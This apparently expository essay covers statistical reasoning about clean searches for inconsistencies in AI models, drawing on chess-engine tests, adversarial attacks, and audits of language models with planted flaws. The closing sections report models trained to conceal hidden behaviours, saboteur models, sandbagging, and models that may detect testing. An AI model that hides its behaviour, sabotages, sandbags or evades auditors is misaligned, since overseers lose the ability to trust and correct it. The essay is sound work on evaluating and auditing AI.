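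For the weaker model, the range covers eight factors of ten, and three of them lie below one in a million. The tester's belief in a rate below one in a million therefore starts at 3/8, or 37.5%. To update it, he multiplies the prior weight of each rate p by (1 − p)^10,000, the probability of a clean run at that rate. This is close to zero for a rate of 1 in 1,000, 37% for 1 in 10,000, 90% for 1 in 100,000 and 99% for one in a million. The clean run thus practically rules out the high rates and hardly touches the low ones. Adding up the surviving weight gives

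P(rate < 10^-6 | clean) = ∫ from 10^-9 to 10^-6 of (1 − p)^n dp/p, divided by ∫ from 10^-9 to M of (1 − p)^n dp/p

where n is 10,000 and M is the highest rate the tester considered possible, 0.1 for the weaker model and 0.00001 for the stronger.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean run, judged beforehand | 59% | 98.9% |
| Belief in a rate below one in a million, before | 37.5% | 75% |
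| The same belief after the clean run | 63% | 75.7% |
| Chance that the next test finds a violation, before | 1 in 184 | 1 in 921,000 |
| The same chance after the clean run | 1 in 109,000 | 1 in 958,000 |

The clean run cuts the weaker model's residual risk to about a six-hundredth of what it was, but it lowers the stronger model's risk by only 4%. The tester should still trust the stronger model more, both before and after the search, but the search adds very little to that trust.

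Both priors so far assume that some violations exist. Suppose the tester instead gives a 10% probability to the hypothesis that a model has none, and spreads the other 90% as before. After the clean run, this probability rises to 15.8% for the weaker model and 10.1% for the stronger. The increase is larger for the weaker model because the search had a 41% chance of finding a violation if that model had any, compared with 1.1% for the stronger model. The clean run therefore raises the odds of "no violations" by a factor of 1.68 for the weaker model and 1.01 for the stronger.

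A violation would have been far more informative. If exactly one of the 10,000 tests had failed, the tester's belief that the stronger model's violation rate is below one in a million would have dropped from 75% to about 10%. Before the tests, his expected change in belief was zero, because a large drop was much less likely than a tiny rise.

The tester would need about 2.4 million clean tests of the stronger model to get as much evidence for "no violations" as 10,000 provide for the weaker one. Longer runs also make the difference between the priors matter less. After a million clean tests, he would be about 96.5% confident, for each model, that the rate is below one in a million. By then the tests would have eliminated nearly all the high rates that he had initially considered possible only for the weaker model.

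### Using only the beliefs one can defend

A critic could question almost every number in those priors, including the stronger model's maximum rate of 1 in 100,000 and the lower limit of one in a billion. If the lower limit were one in a trillion, the same test results would move the belief about the weaker model from 54.5% to 77% instead of from 37.5% to 63%.

An alternative is a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It belongs to the Beta family, which engineers have often used to assess software. Although a uniform prior looks neutral, it leaves out most of what people know about a leading chess engine. It implies a 50% chance that the model fails more than half its tests, and only a one-in-a-million chance that its failure rate is below one in a million. After 10,000 clean tests, the probability of a rate that low would be about 1%.

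*Conservative Bayesian inference* lets an assessor use prior knowledge without specifying a full prior. He states only the beliefs he can defend, and the method finds, among the many priors that satisfy them, the one that gives the least favourable answer. Engineers developed it for safety-critical software, such as the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. In its basic form, which Salako and Zhao (2022) review in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most a small value ε, the developers' "engineering goal". He wants to know how sure he can be, after n tests without a failure, that the rate is at or below a less demanding limit b.

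The worst prior puts all of the belief θ exactly at ε, the highest rate that meets the goal, because a model with that rate is the least likely to pass the tests. It puts the remaining belief just above b, because among the unacceptable rates this is the one most likely to survive them. The lowest confidence that the clean run can justify is then

θ(1 − ε)^n / [ θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n ]

Suppose an assessor can justify 75% confidence that a model's violation rate is at most one in a million, and has to show that it is at most one in 100,000. His guaranteed confidence in the one-in-100,000 limit is 76.6% after 10,000 clean tests, 88% after 100,000, and above 99.99% after a million. If he had to show that the rate is at most one in a million, no number of clean tests would guarantee him more than 75% confidence, because the worst prior would put the acceptable and unacceptable rates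 too close together for testing to distinguish them.

### What the caution costs

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare how many tests this approach requires with how many a uniform prior requires. In their example, an assessor wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 inputs correctly. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean tests are enough. A conservative assessor keeps only three numbers from that prior: the probabilities that the failure rate is below one in a million, between one in a million and a second boundary, and above that boundary. This assessor needs between 39,000 and 47,000 clean tests, depending on where the second boundary lies. For two other targets that also take 4,602 tests under the uniform prior, the conservative assessor needs between 41,000 and 52,000. Dropping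 the unsupported details of the prior therefore multiplies the number of tests by roughly nine to eleven.

The worst prior for this problem again concentrates belief on the most harmful failure rates, those low enough for the tests to have missed and high enough to threaten the next 46 inputs. The clean run has ruled out very high rates, and at very low rates the next 46 inputs would go well. When the second boundary is 1 in 10,000, Salako and Muhammad's formula puts 99.99% of the prior belief on a rate of about 1 in 4,200.

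A prior belief that the program has no faults at all is especially valuable. Suppose an assessor can defend a 10% probability that a model has no violations, but can defend no claim about its violation rate if it has some. Strigini and Povyakalo solved this case in 2013. After 10,000 clean tests, the worst-case chance that the next test finds a violation is about 1 in 9,100. For the stronger model in the worked example, the log-uniform prior with the same 10% gives a chance of about one in a million. Part of this hundredfold difference comes from assuming that the rate cannot exceed 1 in 100,000, which by itself improves the worst case to about 1 in 112,000. The rest comes from spreading the belief evenly over the factors of ten below that limit. The assessor has to ask how well he can support each assumption.

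If he can't defend any assumption about the prior, the method gives him no guarantee, because some prior would always make the next failure almost certain, however many tests the model had passed. This is close to the sceptic's position on clean searches, and it shows that the position assumes nobody knows anything about the model except its test results.

A cautious prior does not protect an assessor who wrongly assumes that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes doubts about independence in the worst case. Its model of testing has two unknowns, the failure rate p and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. If λ is 1, the tests all pass or all fail together, so a clean run of any length has probability 1 − p, which is 99% at a failure rate of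 1 in 100. If the tests were independent, 10,000 clean results at that rate would be practically impossible. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability* shows that even a slight doubt about independence can make more clean tests *lower* an assessor's confidence. Suppose an assessor gives a 75% probability to a good model with a violation rate of exactly one in a million and independent tests. He gives 24% to a bad model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 and independent tests, and 1% to a bad model with the same rate whose tests all pass or fail together. After 10,000 clean tests, his confidence that the model is good has risen to 98.7%. After 5 million, it has fallen to 34%. He would expect a good model to have failed about five times by then, but he would expect a clean run from a bad model whose tests all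 pass or fail together.

In the same example, five isolated failures in 5 million tests would have made him almost certain that the model is good, because they would have refuted the idea that the tests all pass or all fail together. Salako and Zhao report that in some scenarios a run without failures gives less confidence than a run with some. An assessor who also allowed for failure rates below one in a million would have another explanation for the long run without failures, and would lose less confidence. Under the conservative method, he can use that explanation only if he can defend it.

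### Can testing establish very high reliability?

Engineers had this argument about aircraft and power stations long before anyone tested language models. The standard references are two papers from 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems*. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To support that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion flight hours without such an error, which would take a thousand aircraft some 340 years of continuous flying.

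Consistency tests are much cheaper than flight hours, so they can establish lower failure rates. Showing that Leela's violation rate is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion clean comparisons, 7,500 times as many as in the mirror experiment. That would be expensive but conceivable. A test of that size is much harder to imagine for language models if people have to check the questions. On any budget, some violation rates are too low to verify.

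An assessor can use evidence other than tests. Salako and Muhammad list successful use of the software elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code, and the quality of the development process. Such evidence can justify a prior that already favours very low failure rates, so that testing has to supply only part of the evidence. They agree that demonstrating ultra-high reliability is often infeasible, and cite Littlewood and Strigini for the view that Bayesian inference can ease the problem. But they add that under conservative inference the prior beliefs will then strongly influence the result.

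A clean search is evidence against a high violation rate, but it barely helps distinguish between very low ones. Suppose an assessor is unsure whether a model's violation rate is one in 100 million or one in a billion. A run of 10,000 tests would find no violations more than 99.9% of the time at either rate, so a clean result would barely change his view. If he ends up 99% sure of the lower rate, he must have been almost 99% sure before testing.

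The argument therefore depends on what other evidence there is for consistency, and some of it could be very strong. For example, a programmer could write a chess engine that turns every position round before evaluating it, so that the player to move always has the white pieces. If the engine is deterministic, a position and its mirror image must get the same evaluation. Anyone who had checked the code could reasonably think it very likely that the engine never violates the mirror rule, and a search for violations would mainly be a check for programming errors.

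For most rules and most language models, nobody can offer an argument of that kind. The usual evidence is that the model is capable and that its predecessors had been getting more consistent. This supports a modest prior for simple rules such as negation. For Bayes' rule, dose-response questions and reasoning about hidden facts, the record is too uneven to justify believing that violations are rarer than 1 in 100,000. If a tester assumes this anyway, almost any clean search will produce a reassuring posterior, but that posterior gives a critic who rejects the assumption no reason to be reassured.

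## What changes when the search is directed?

A directed search can find rare violations much faster than random testing. Finding none can then be stronger evidence that the model is reliable, but the tester can no longer calculate the strength of that evidence from the number of tests. The tester needs to know how likely the whole search was to find a violation if one existed.

### A better search can overturn a clean one

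Fluri and colleagues ran their genetic algorithm on Leela using chess positions without pawns, where rotating or reflecting the board should leave the evaluation unchanged. The algorithm started from 1,000 random boards and scored each by how much Leela's evaluation changed when the board was rotated 180 degrees. It bred new boards from the highest scorers for up to 20 generations, then restarted with a fresh population, until it had examined 50,000 positions. For comparison, the researchers also examined 50,000 random positions.

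With Leela searching 1,600 nodes per position, the genetic algorithm found up to nine times as many large violations as random sampling. One of its three runs found a discrepancy above 1.0, which is half the distance between a certain loss and a certain win. Random sampling found none that large. A tester who used random sampling with a threshold of 1.0 would therefore have reported no violations in 50,000 positions, although one existed.

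The genetic algorithm's discovery refuted the claim that no violation exists, but not the random sample's evidence that violations are rare. By the rule of three, finding no violations in 50,000 random positions supports a violation rate below about 1 in 16,700, and a single violation is compatible with a far lower rate.

The other two runs found nothing above 1.0, so a tester who had run the algorithm only once could easily have found nothing with the directed search either. One success in three runs gives only a very rough estimate of how often the algorithm succeeds at that threshold, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 91%.

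The algorithm also found fewer *small* discrepancies than random sampling. It selected for large ones, which drew it towards particular kinds of board, and it compared each board only with its 180-degree rotation. Fluri and colleagues' main experiment with random positions instead took the largest difference over seven transformations of each board. The share of boards on which a directed search finds violations is therefore not an estimate of the violation rate.

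In their legal experiment, the same researchers rephrased one fact in each of 500 human rights cases and checked whether the model changed its verdict on whether there had been a breach. When they picked facts at random and tried 30 rephrasings per case, verdicts changed only where the model had been close to undecided. They then rephrased the fact the model weighted most heavily, with three rephrasings per case. Half of the "no breach" verdicts flipped, as did 7% of the "breach" verdicts. A tester who cared only about confident verdicts would have found no inconsistencies in the random search, even though it used ten times as many rephrasings.

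### Direction can also make a search worse

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small language models on records of chess games. They compared several searchers on the same models, testing whether the models always continued a legal game with a legal move. This tests correctness rather than consistency, because the rules of chess are known, but it shows how much the result depends on the searcher.

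In ordinary tests, the models trained on large collections of games made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then had an attacker play White against each model from 1,000 openings. The attacker made only legal moves and succeeded if the model replied with an illegal one. The table gives the share of games in which five attackers succeeded against three of the models, all trained only to predict the next move. The last three figures in the right-hand column are calculated from changes that the paper reports.

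| How the attacker chose White's moves | Model trained on 500,000 random games | Model trained on 10 million random games | Model trained on 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 95.4% | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| The move the model thought most likely | 41.9% | 17.2% | 28.7% |
| The move that made an illegal reply most likely | 99.6% | 97.2% | just under 39% |
| The move that most confused a readout of the board from the model's internals | 88.6% | 54.1% | about 6% |
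| The move the model thought least likely | 94.6% | 51.6% | about 7% |

The attacker that looked one move ahead for an illegal reply was always the strongest. Against the model trained on 10 million games, the other two attackers designed to induce errors did worse than random moves. Finding no errors with either of them would therefore have been weaker evidence of the model's reliability than finding none with random moves.

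One of these weak attackers had access to the model's internals. It used a *probe*, a simple program trained to read the current board position from the model's internal state, and tried to make that reading wrong. In about 86% of the cases where it forced an illegal move from the 10-million-game model, the board read by the probe showed that the move was illegal. The model was evidently not using the information the probe read to choose its moves. In the human rights experiment, by contrast, the internals had pointed to a fact that affected the verdict. Access to a model's internals helps only if the searcher looks at something that influences the answers.

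The model trained on human games looked much sounder than the others, but this depended on familiar openings. When Balogh and Jelasity started the games with 10 random legal moves by each player, the strongest attacker's success rate rose from just under 39% to 67%. With 30 random moves each, it reached 86%.

Even the model's settings changed which searches worked. The attacker that played the least likely moves succeeded in 52% of games against the 10-million-game model when the model always gave its most likely answer, and in 94% when the model drew at random from its four most likely options at each step. A detection probability measured on one model, or under one setting, may therefore be wrong for another.

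### Updating on a failed search

Kaur uses q for the probability that a search succeeds, and this paragraph uses it for the detection probability, d. If a model without violations always passes, a clean search multiplies the odds of a violation by 1 − q. From a prior of 50%, a clean search leaves a 9% chance of a violation if q = 0.9 and a 47% chance if q = 0.1. The result also depends on the prior. From a prior of 90%, a clean search with q = 0.9 still leaves a 47% chance.

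People who search for lost ships and aircraft apply the same rule place by place. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, two years of searching failed to locate the wreck. Stone, Keller and colleagues then drew up a new probability map for the French investigators, which they describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014). For each of 75,000 possible locations, they multiplied its probability by the chance that the earlier searches would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results to add up to one. This shifted probability from the places that had been searched well to the others. A search guided by the new map found the wreck within a week.

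The wreck had to be somewhere, but a model may have no violations. Suppose a tester gives a 50% probability to no violations, 30% to violations only in chess middle games and 20% to violations only in endgames. He runs a search that would find a middle-game violation 90% of the time and never looks at endgames. If the search finds nothing, the probability of no violations rises to 68% and the probability of middle-game violations falls to 4%. But the probability of endgame violations rises from 20% to 27%, so he should trust the model less in endgames even though he should trust it more overall.

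### When acceptable models fail too

The rule above assumes that a search never finds anything in a good model. This can be false for two reasons. A faulty paraphrase may produce an apparent violation in a consistent model. And if the tester is willing to accept a model with a few violations, a strong search may find one in an acceptable model.

Kaur therefore uses two rates. The first, q1, is the probability that the procedure succeeds against a bad model, and the second, q0, is the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After n independent clean runs, the likelihood ratio is

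[ (1 − q1) / (1 − q0) ]^n

and a ratio below 1 favours the acceptable model. A single clean run, where P is the prior probability that the model is bad, leaves a probability of

(1 − q1)P / [ (1 − q1)P + (1 − q0)(1 − P) ]

*Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) gives the same formula for a sensor that fails to register a target, where q1 is the sensor's detection rate and q0 is its false-alarm rate.

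Suppose a procedure succeeds against 90% of bad models and 10% of acceptable ones. One clean run multiplies the odds that a model is bad by 1/9, which lowers a 50% probability to 10%. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 random prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence if a bad model failed on 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000. If the procedure instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, one clean run would multiply the odds by only 2/3, and five clean runs would provide less evidence than one clean run of the first procedure. If the two rates were equal, a clean run would provide no evidence.

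Kaur concludes that a high attack success rate does not by itself make a clean result informative, and says the evidence depends on the gap between the two rates. But the gap can mislead because the formula uses the ratio of the two failure probabilities. With success rates of 99% and 90%, the gap is 9 percentage points and a clean run favours the acceptable model by ten to one. With rates of 50% and 10%, the gap is 40 points, but a clean run favours the acceptable model by less than two to one.

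Balogh and Jelasity's games provide measured rates for this. Suppose a tester has one of the two models trained on random games and wants to know which. The strongest attacker fails in 0.4% of games against the 500,000-game model and 2.8% against the 10-million-game model, so a single failure favours the 10-million-game model by seven to one. A player making random moves fails in 4.6% and 32.7% of games, which also gives about seven to one, and the attacker that plays the least likely moves gives nine to one. The strongest attacker's ratio is rough because it rests on only four failures in 1,000 games against the 500,000-game model, but its higher success rate gave it no clear advantage in telling the two models apart.

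The strongest attacker is the best of the five for deciding whether a model is *perfectly* sound. A sound model would never make an illegal move, so q0 is zero and only q1 matters. Which search is better therefore depends on the question the tester is asking.

Kaur chose the 90% and 10% rates for illustration, and no published procedure is known to achieve them. No one knows whether a directed search can keep a high success rate as violations become rarer, which Kaur calls the most important open question about the limits of testing. The chess results do not settle it. If a genetic algorithm always found nine times as many violations as random sampling, 400,000 of its positions would contain as many violations as about 3.6 million random ones, but it would still need ten times as many positions to find violations that were ten times rarer. To keep its success rate, the search would need a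 larger advantage over random sampling as violations became rarer. Fluri and colleagues expect that only directed searches may be able to find the inconsistencies of future models, and they doubt whether even these will find the important ones efficiently.

### Counting campaigns instead of queries

The n in Kaur's formula is the number of *campaigns*. An expert who asks a model a hundred questions, choosing each based on the previous answers, has run one campaign, because the questions depend on one another. q1 is the chance that the whole sequence succeeds. Someone who used n = 100 with rates of 90% and 10% would multiply the odds by 1/9 a hundred times and conclude that the chance of a bad model was less than one in 10^95. Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the formula in their own favour.

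For the same reason, the rule of three does not apply to the 50,000 positions in one run of the genetic algorithm, most of which descended from earlier positions in that run. A run that found no violations would count as one trial, and its value as evidence would depend on how often the algorithm finds violations in models that have them.

A second trial has to start from scratch, and Kaur asks for a different operator or random seed and no information carried over from the first campaign. Repeating the same procedure may achieve nothing. Most of Balogh and Jelasity's attackers follow a fixed rule, and the models in their main experiment always gave their most likely answer, so a second game from the same opening would be identical to the first. This is why the experiment needed 1,000 different openings.

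### Blind spots that every campaign shares

Search campaigns with different operators and seeds can still miss the same inconsistencies. The genetic algorithm scored boards only on half-turns, so more seeds would not have directed it towards boards that Leela misjudges only when they are reflected along a diagonal.

Suppose a tester thinks a model has a 50% chance of containing a violation. He has a search method that either finds such violations 90% of the time or cannot find them at all, and he considers the two possibilities equally likely. If a violation exists, one campaign then has a 45% chance of finding it. The table compares this method with one that has a 45% chance of success in every campaign, independently of the others.

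| Clean campaigns | Chance of a violation if campaigns are independent | Chance of a violation if they share the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| 2 | 23.2% | 33.6% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 33.3% |

After k clean campaigns with the shared blind spot, the odds of a violation are the prior odds multiplied by

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1^k

The second term soon becomes negligible but the first stays constant, so from a prior of 50%, the chance of a violation cannot fall below one in three. In general, if a method has probability b of being unable to detect a violation that exists, repeating it can never multiply the odds of a violation by less than b. If b is 10%, a tester who starts at 50% cannot get below 9%. To get below 1%, he has to be about 99% sure that the method can detect a violation.

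In this example, the first two campaigns provide nearly all the evidence the method can give. If there is still a violation after them, it is about 99% likely that the method is blind to it, so the tester should try another method. Suppose he finds one that is just as likely to be blind and just as good at finding the violations it can detect, and that its blindness is independent of the first method's. One clean campaign with the new method would lower the chance of a violation from 33% to 22%, while another thousand with the old one would leave it at about 33%.

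The search for Flight 447 had a blind spot of this kind. Each of the aircraft's two flight recorders carried a beacon that should have sent out sound under water, and two ships listened for it for 31 days. Stone and colleagues assumed that the equipment had a 90% chance of detecting a working beacon within 1,730 metres, and that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash. They thought it likely that the beacons had survived or failed together, and put the overall chance of detection at 77%. A location the ships had covered therefore kept 23% of its earlier weight. If the ships had covered it again and the team had counted this as an independent search, the weight would have fallen to 5%.

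The wreck was in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. When investigators recovered one of the beacons and connected it to a fully charged battery, it produced no signal. Stone and colleagues infer that both beacons had failed, in which case no amount of careful listening would have found the wreck.

The team had suspected this and had drawn a second map assuming the beacons were dead. The wreck was in a high-probability area of that map. They later wrote that they should have treated the location and the failure of the beacons as a joint problem. They had been more cautious about the aircraft and ships that looked for floating debris during the first six days. It seemed so unlikely that a working search would find nothing for that long that they gave a 70% probability that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason. The weight of a location could then fall by no more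 than 30%, even if planes had flown over it many times.

A consistency tester can make the same allowance but needs a basis for the number, and could get one by trying the method on models known to contain violations. This may still miss a blind spot if the model under test can detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

### Severity and probability

The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives a different account of what a passed test shows. According to her *Severe Testing* (2019), a conjecture has not passed a severe test if people have kept it while doing little or nothing that would have refuted it. *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) states more exactly that data support a hypothesis only to the extent that it has passed a test that probably would have found it false "just if it is". This probability is the test's *severity*.

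For the hypothesis that a model has no violations, severity is closely related to q. A search that would have found an existing violation 90% of the time is a fairly severe test, but passing one that would have found it 10% of the time means very little. The words "just if" also rule out a search that reports violations in good models, so Kaur needs q0.

How severe a test is depends on the exact claim being tested. After 5,000 clean random tests, the claim that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000 has passed a severe test, but the claim that *no* violations exist has not, because the tests would almost certainly have missed violations that occur once in a billion inputs. Mayo and Spanos (2006) defend this use of error rates in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, arguing that a test's error probabilities, which statisticians usually calculate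 before seeing the data, also matter for what they can infer afterwards.

A Bayesian can agree with nearly all of this so far, but the two accounts differ over prior beliefs. Mayo distinguishes claims that are well tested from claims that are highly probable, and thinks this difference explains why experts so often disagree about how to reform statistics. Suppose a tester is 99% sure that a language model violates Bayes' rule somewhere, and a search with q = 0.9 finds nothing. The claim that the model has no violations has passed a test with 90% severity. But the tester's probability of a violation falls only from 99% to about 91%, so he should still think the claim is false.

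Conversely, a Bayesian who has read the code of a chess engine that turns every position round can already be almost certain that it obeys the mirror rule, so a search with q = 0.1 adds almost nothing to his confidence. On Mayo's account, the search still provides hardly any evidence for the claim, however probable the claim is. Calling the claim well tested would require showing that the inspection of the code would probably have uncovered a mistake.

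Probability is more useful than severity for deciding whether to use a model, because a person who still thinks a violation is 91% likely after a severe test should act on that belief. Severity is better for reporting a search. Two readers with different priors can agree that a search had a 90% chance of finding a violation if one existed, and each can then calculate their own posterior. If the developer publishes only a posterior, readers can't tell how much of it came from the search and how much from the developer's prior confidence in the model.

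The accounts also treat an unknown q differently. In the blind-spot example, the Bayesian averages over the two possibilities and gets 33%. The severity of a long series of campaigns is either close to 100% or zero, and the tester does not know which. If he follows Mayo, he cannot claim that the model has passed a severe test until he has shown that his method can find violations of the relevant kind. The Bayesian calculation does not require him to show this, but its result depends on his guess that the method has an even chance of being blind.

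## How can the searcher's strength be measured?

A tester can measure how often a search finds violations that exist by running it on a *positive control*, a model known to contain violations. Medical laboratories do the same when they test a sample known to contain a virus alongside patients' samples. If the test misses the virus in the control, the patients' negative results mean little.

A positive control for a chess engine is easy to build. A tester could put a short program between Leela and the search that passes on Leela's evaluations, except that it reports the position as certainly lost whenever White has knights on two chosen squares. In the mirror image the knights are black, so the program passes on Leela's evaluation unchanged. The pair then breaks the mirror rule unless Leela had already evaluated the original position as lost. The tester can use different squares or rarer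 patterns to make many controls, some easy to detect and some hard, and count how often the search finds the fault.

The share of controls on which the search succeeds is an estimate of the detection probability d, which gives the likelihood ratio 1/(1 − d). It takes many controls to show that d is high. If the search succeeds on all n of them, the rule of three puts the 95% lower bound on d at about 1 − 3/n, so the tester can count on a clean search to favour "no violations" by only about n to 3. Twenty successes out of 20 support a ratio of about 7 to 1, and a ratio of 100 to 1 takes 299 controls without a miss.

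The tester also needs some models without violations, to see how often the search raises a false alarm.

### Planting a weakness in an image classifier

Researchers who defend image classifiers have a long history of searching for failures and missing them. They try to prevent *adversarial examples*, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer. An adversarial example violates a consistency rule, because two images that look the same should get the same label. Researchers who invent a defence usually attack their own classifier, find few adversarial examples, and report that it is robust. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have proposed hundreds of defences and only a handful have held up.

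Until then, critics mostly had to break a defence to discredit it. Zimmermann and colleagues compare this to having to disprove a theorem before rejecting its proof, when pointing to a faulty line should be enough. They therefore devised a test of the attack itself.

Most image classifiers have a *feature extractor*, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a last layer, which turns those numbers into a label. The test keeps the extractor and replaces the last layer. For each test image, the tester makes randomly altered copies, some well within ε, the maximum distance an attacker may move from the original, and others exactly at ε. The tester then trains a new last layer to give one label to the original and the inner copies and another to the outer copies. If the new layer sorts them all correctly, every outer copy is an adversarial example, because it lies within the permitted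 distance and gets a different label from the original. If it cannot, the tester skips the image.

The tester then runs the original attack on the altered classifier. The score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They keep the extractor because many defences only make adversarial examples harder to find without removing them, for instance by depriving the attack of the gradients it uses to find which way to change the image. The altered classifier still has those obstacles, so an attack that cannot get past them should fail the test.

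Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious images, and an attack may fail because it ignores the detector. For these defences, the tester also runs an inverted version of the test, in which the attack has to find an adversarial example that the detector *does* reject. An attack that ignores the detector may pass the ordinary version but should have trouble with the inverted one.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, all of which had passed peer review with weak evaluations. The original attacks failed the test in 11 cases. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. In one of these, the original attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images, although every image had one. The code had a bug that changed the classifier's behaviour during the attack. After Zimmermann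 and colleagues fixed the bug and let the attack run for 75 steps instead of 20, it found an adversarial example for every image, and the defended classifier's accuracy under attack fell from the published 60% to about 1%. In the other, the original attack had ignored the defence's detector, and an attack that took it into account cut the accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

An attack that fails the test cannot distinguish a robust classifier from a vulnerable one, so its failure to find adversarial examples should not increase confidence in the classifier. The classifier may still be robust. Passing is weaker evidence about an attack than failing, because an inadequate attack can pass. Two of the 13 weak evaluations passed. In one, the researchers used a sound attack to change whatever label the classifier gave, even a wrong one, so the attack sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The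 test missed this error because the altered classifier always labels the original image correctly. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random changes to the image succeeded more than 75% of the time.

The stronger attacks that broke the 13 defences also give some idea of how informative a pass is. Nine of them passed the test, compared with two of the original attacks, so a pass was 4.5 times as common among attacks that worked. The other four failed the test but still broke the defences, which makes sense because an attack can miss many weaknesses and still find enough to refute a claim of robustness. These ratios are rough, because there were only 13 defences and Zimmermann and colleagues did not choose them at random.

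The score also depends on how hard the tester makes the task, so a score of 95% does not mean that the attack has a 95% chance of finding natural adversarial examples in the original classifier. More inner copies make the planted examples rarer, and more outer copies make them more common. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack scores nearly 100%, then checking whether the attack does better than random changes. If it does not, a high score does not show that the attack is strong.

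### Planted flaws in language models

The closest equivalent for language models is an audit in which one team plants a flaw and another team or program looks for it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the largest collection of such controls described here, 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was to praise everything that researchers at Anthropic said while treating other people normally. Another was to slightly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by training models on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to admit to it (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

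The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, a helper model that wrote many varied passages for the target to continue. Success depended just as much on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents, but only 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training in concealment. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary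 conversation by more than about two percentage points.

Some tools made the auditor worse. One altered the target's internal state to make its answers more honest, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, so the auditor wasted effort on them. Balogh and Jelasity's chess attackers had the same problem when they relied on an uninformative readout of the model's internals.

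The auditor's success also varied widely between flaws, which the averages don't show. Using ordinary conversation, it identified excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. It identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts, and in 15 of 16 with the best tools.

Suppose a tester ran this auditor five times with ordinary conversation and assumed that its average success rate, 35.5%, applied to every flaw. He would calculate an 11% chance that all five runs would miss an existing flaw. If the flaw were as hard to find as the bias against regulation, the chance would be 72%. Testers should therefore report detection rates for each kind of flaw and be wary of an average, since it depends on which flaws someone chose to plant.

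*AuditBench* does not measure how often an auditor would accuse a sound model, because the auditor has to make ten guesses every time. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included both kinds of control in a test of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. Detecting three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a detection probability as low as 37%, and raising no false alarms on two benign models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The saboteurs were also easier targets than most of the *AuditBench* models, because they had no training in concealment.

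Results elsewhere vary just as widely. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an automated auditor found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, which gives a 95% interval of 35% to 93%. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. But in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors at the UK AI Security Institute looked for models that hid their abilities. They classified one of five models correctly, then two of five with more access.

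All these auditors were looking for hidden behaviours rather than contradictory answers, so their success rates shouldn't be taken as the detection probability of a consistency search. Their method is easier to apply to such a search. A tester could train a language model to overstate the probability of certain events when a question is phrased in the negative, then check whether the search identifies those events.

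### What a planted flaw does not show

A search can be good at finding planted flaws but bad at finding natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their models are easier to audit than models with natural flaws, because the narrow training used to plant flaws leaves a small, readable trace in the model's internals. Taylor and colleagues note that their planted flaws may instead be harder to find than accidental ones, because the team that planted them was trying to defeat the auditors.

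This uncertainty can matter more than the number of controls. If a search finds 90% of planted violations but natural ones only half as often, a clean result favours "no violations" by 1.8 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. Planting more violations of the same kind would make the 90% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which ratio is right.

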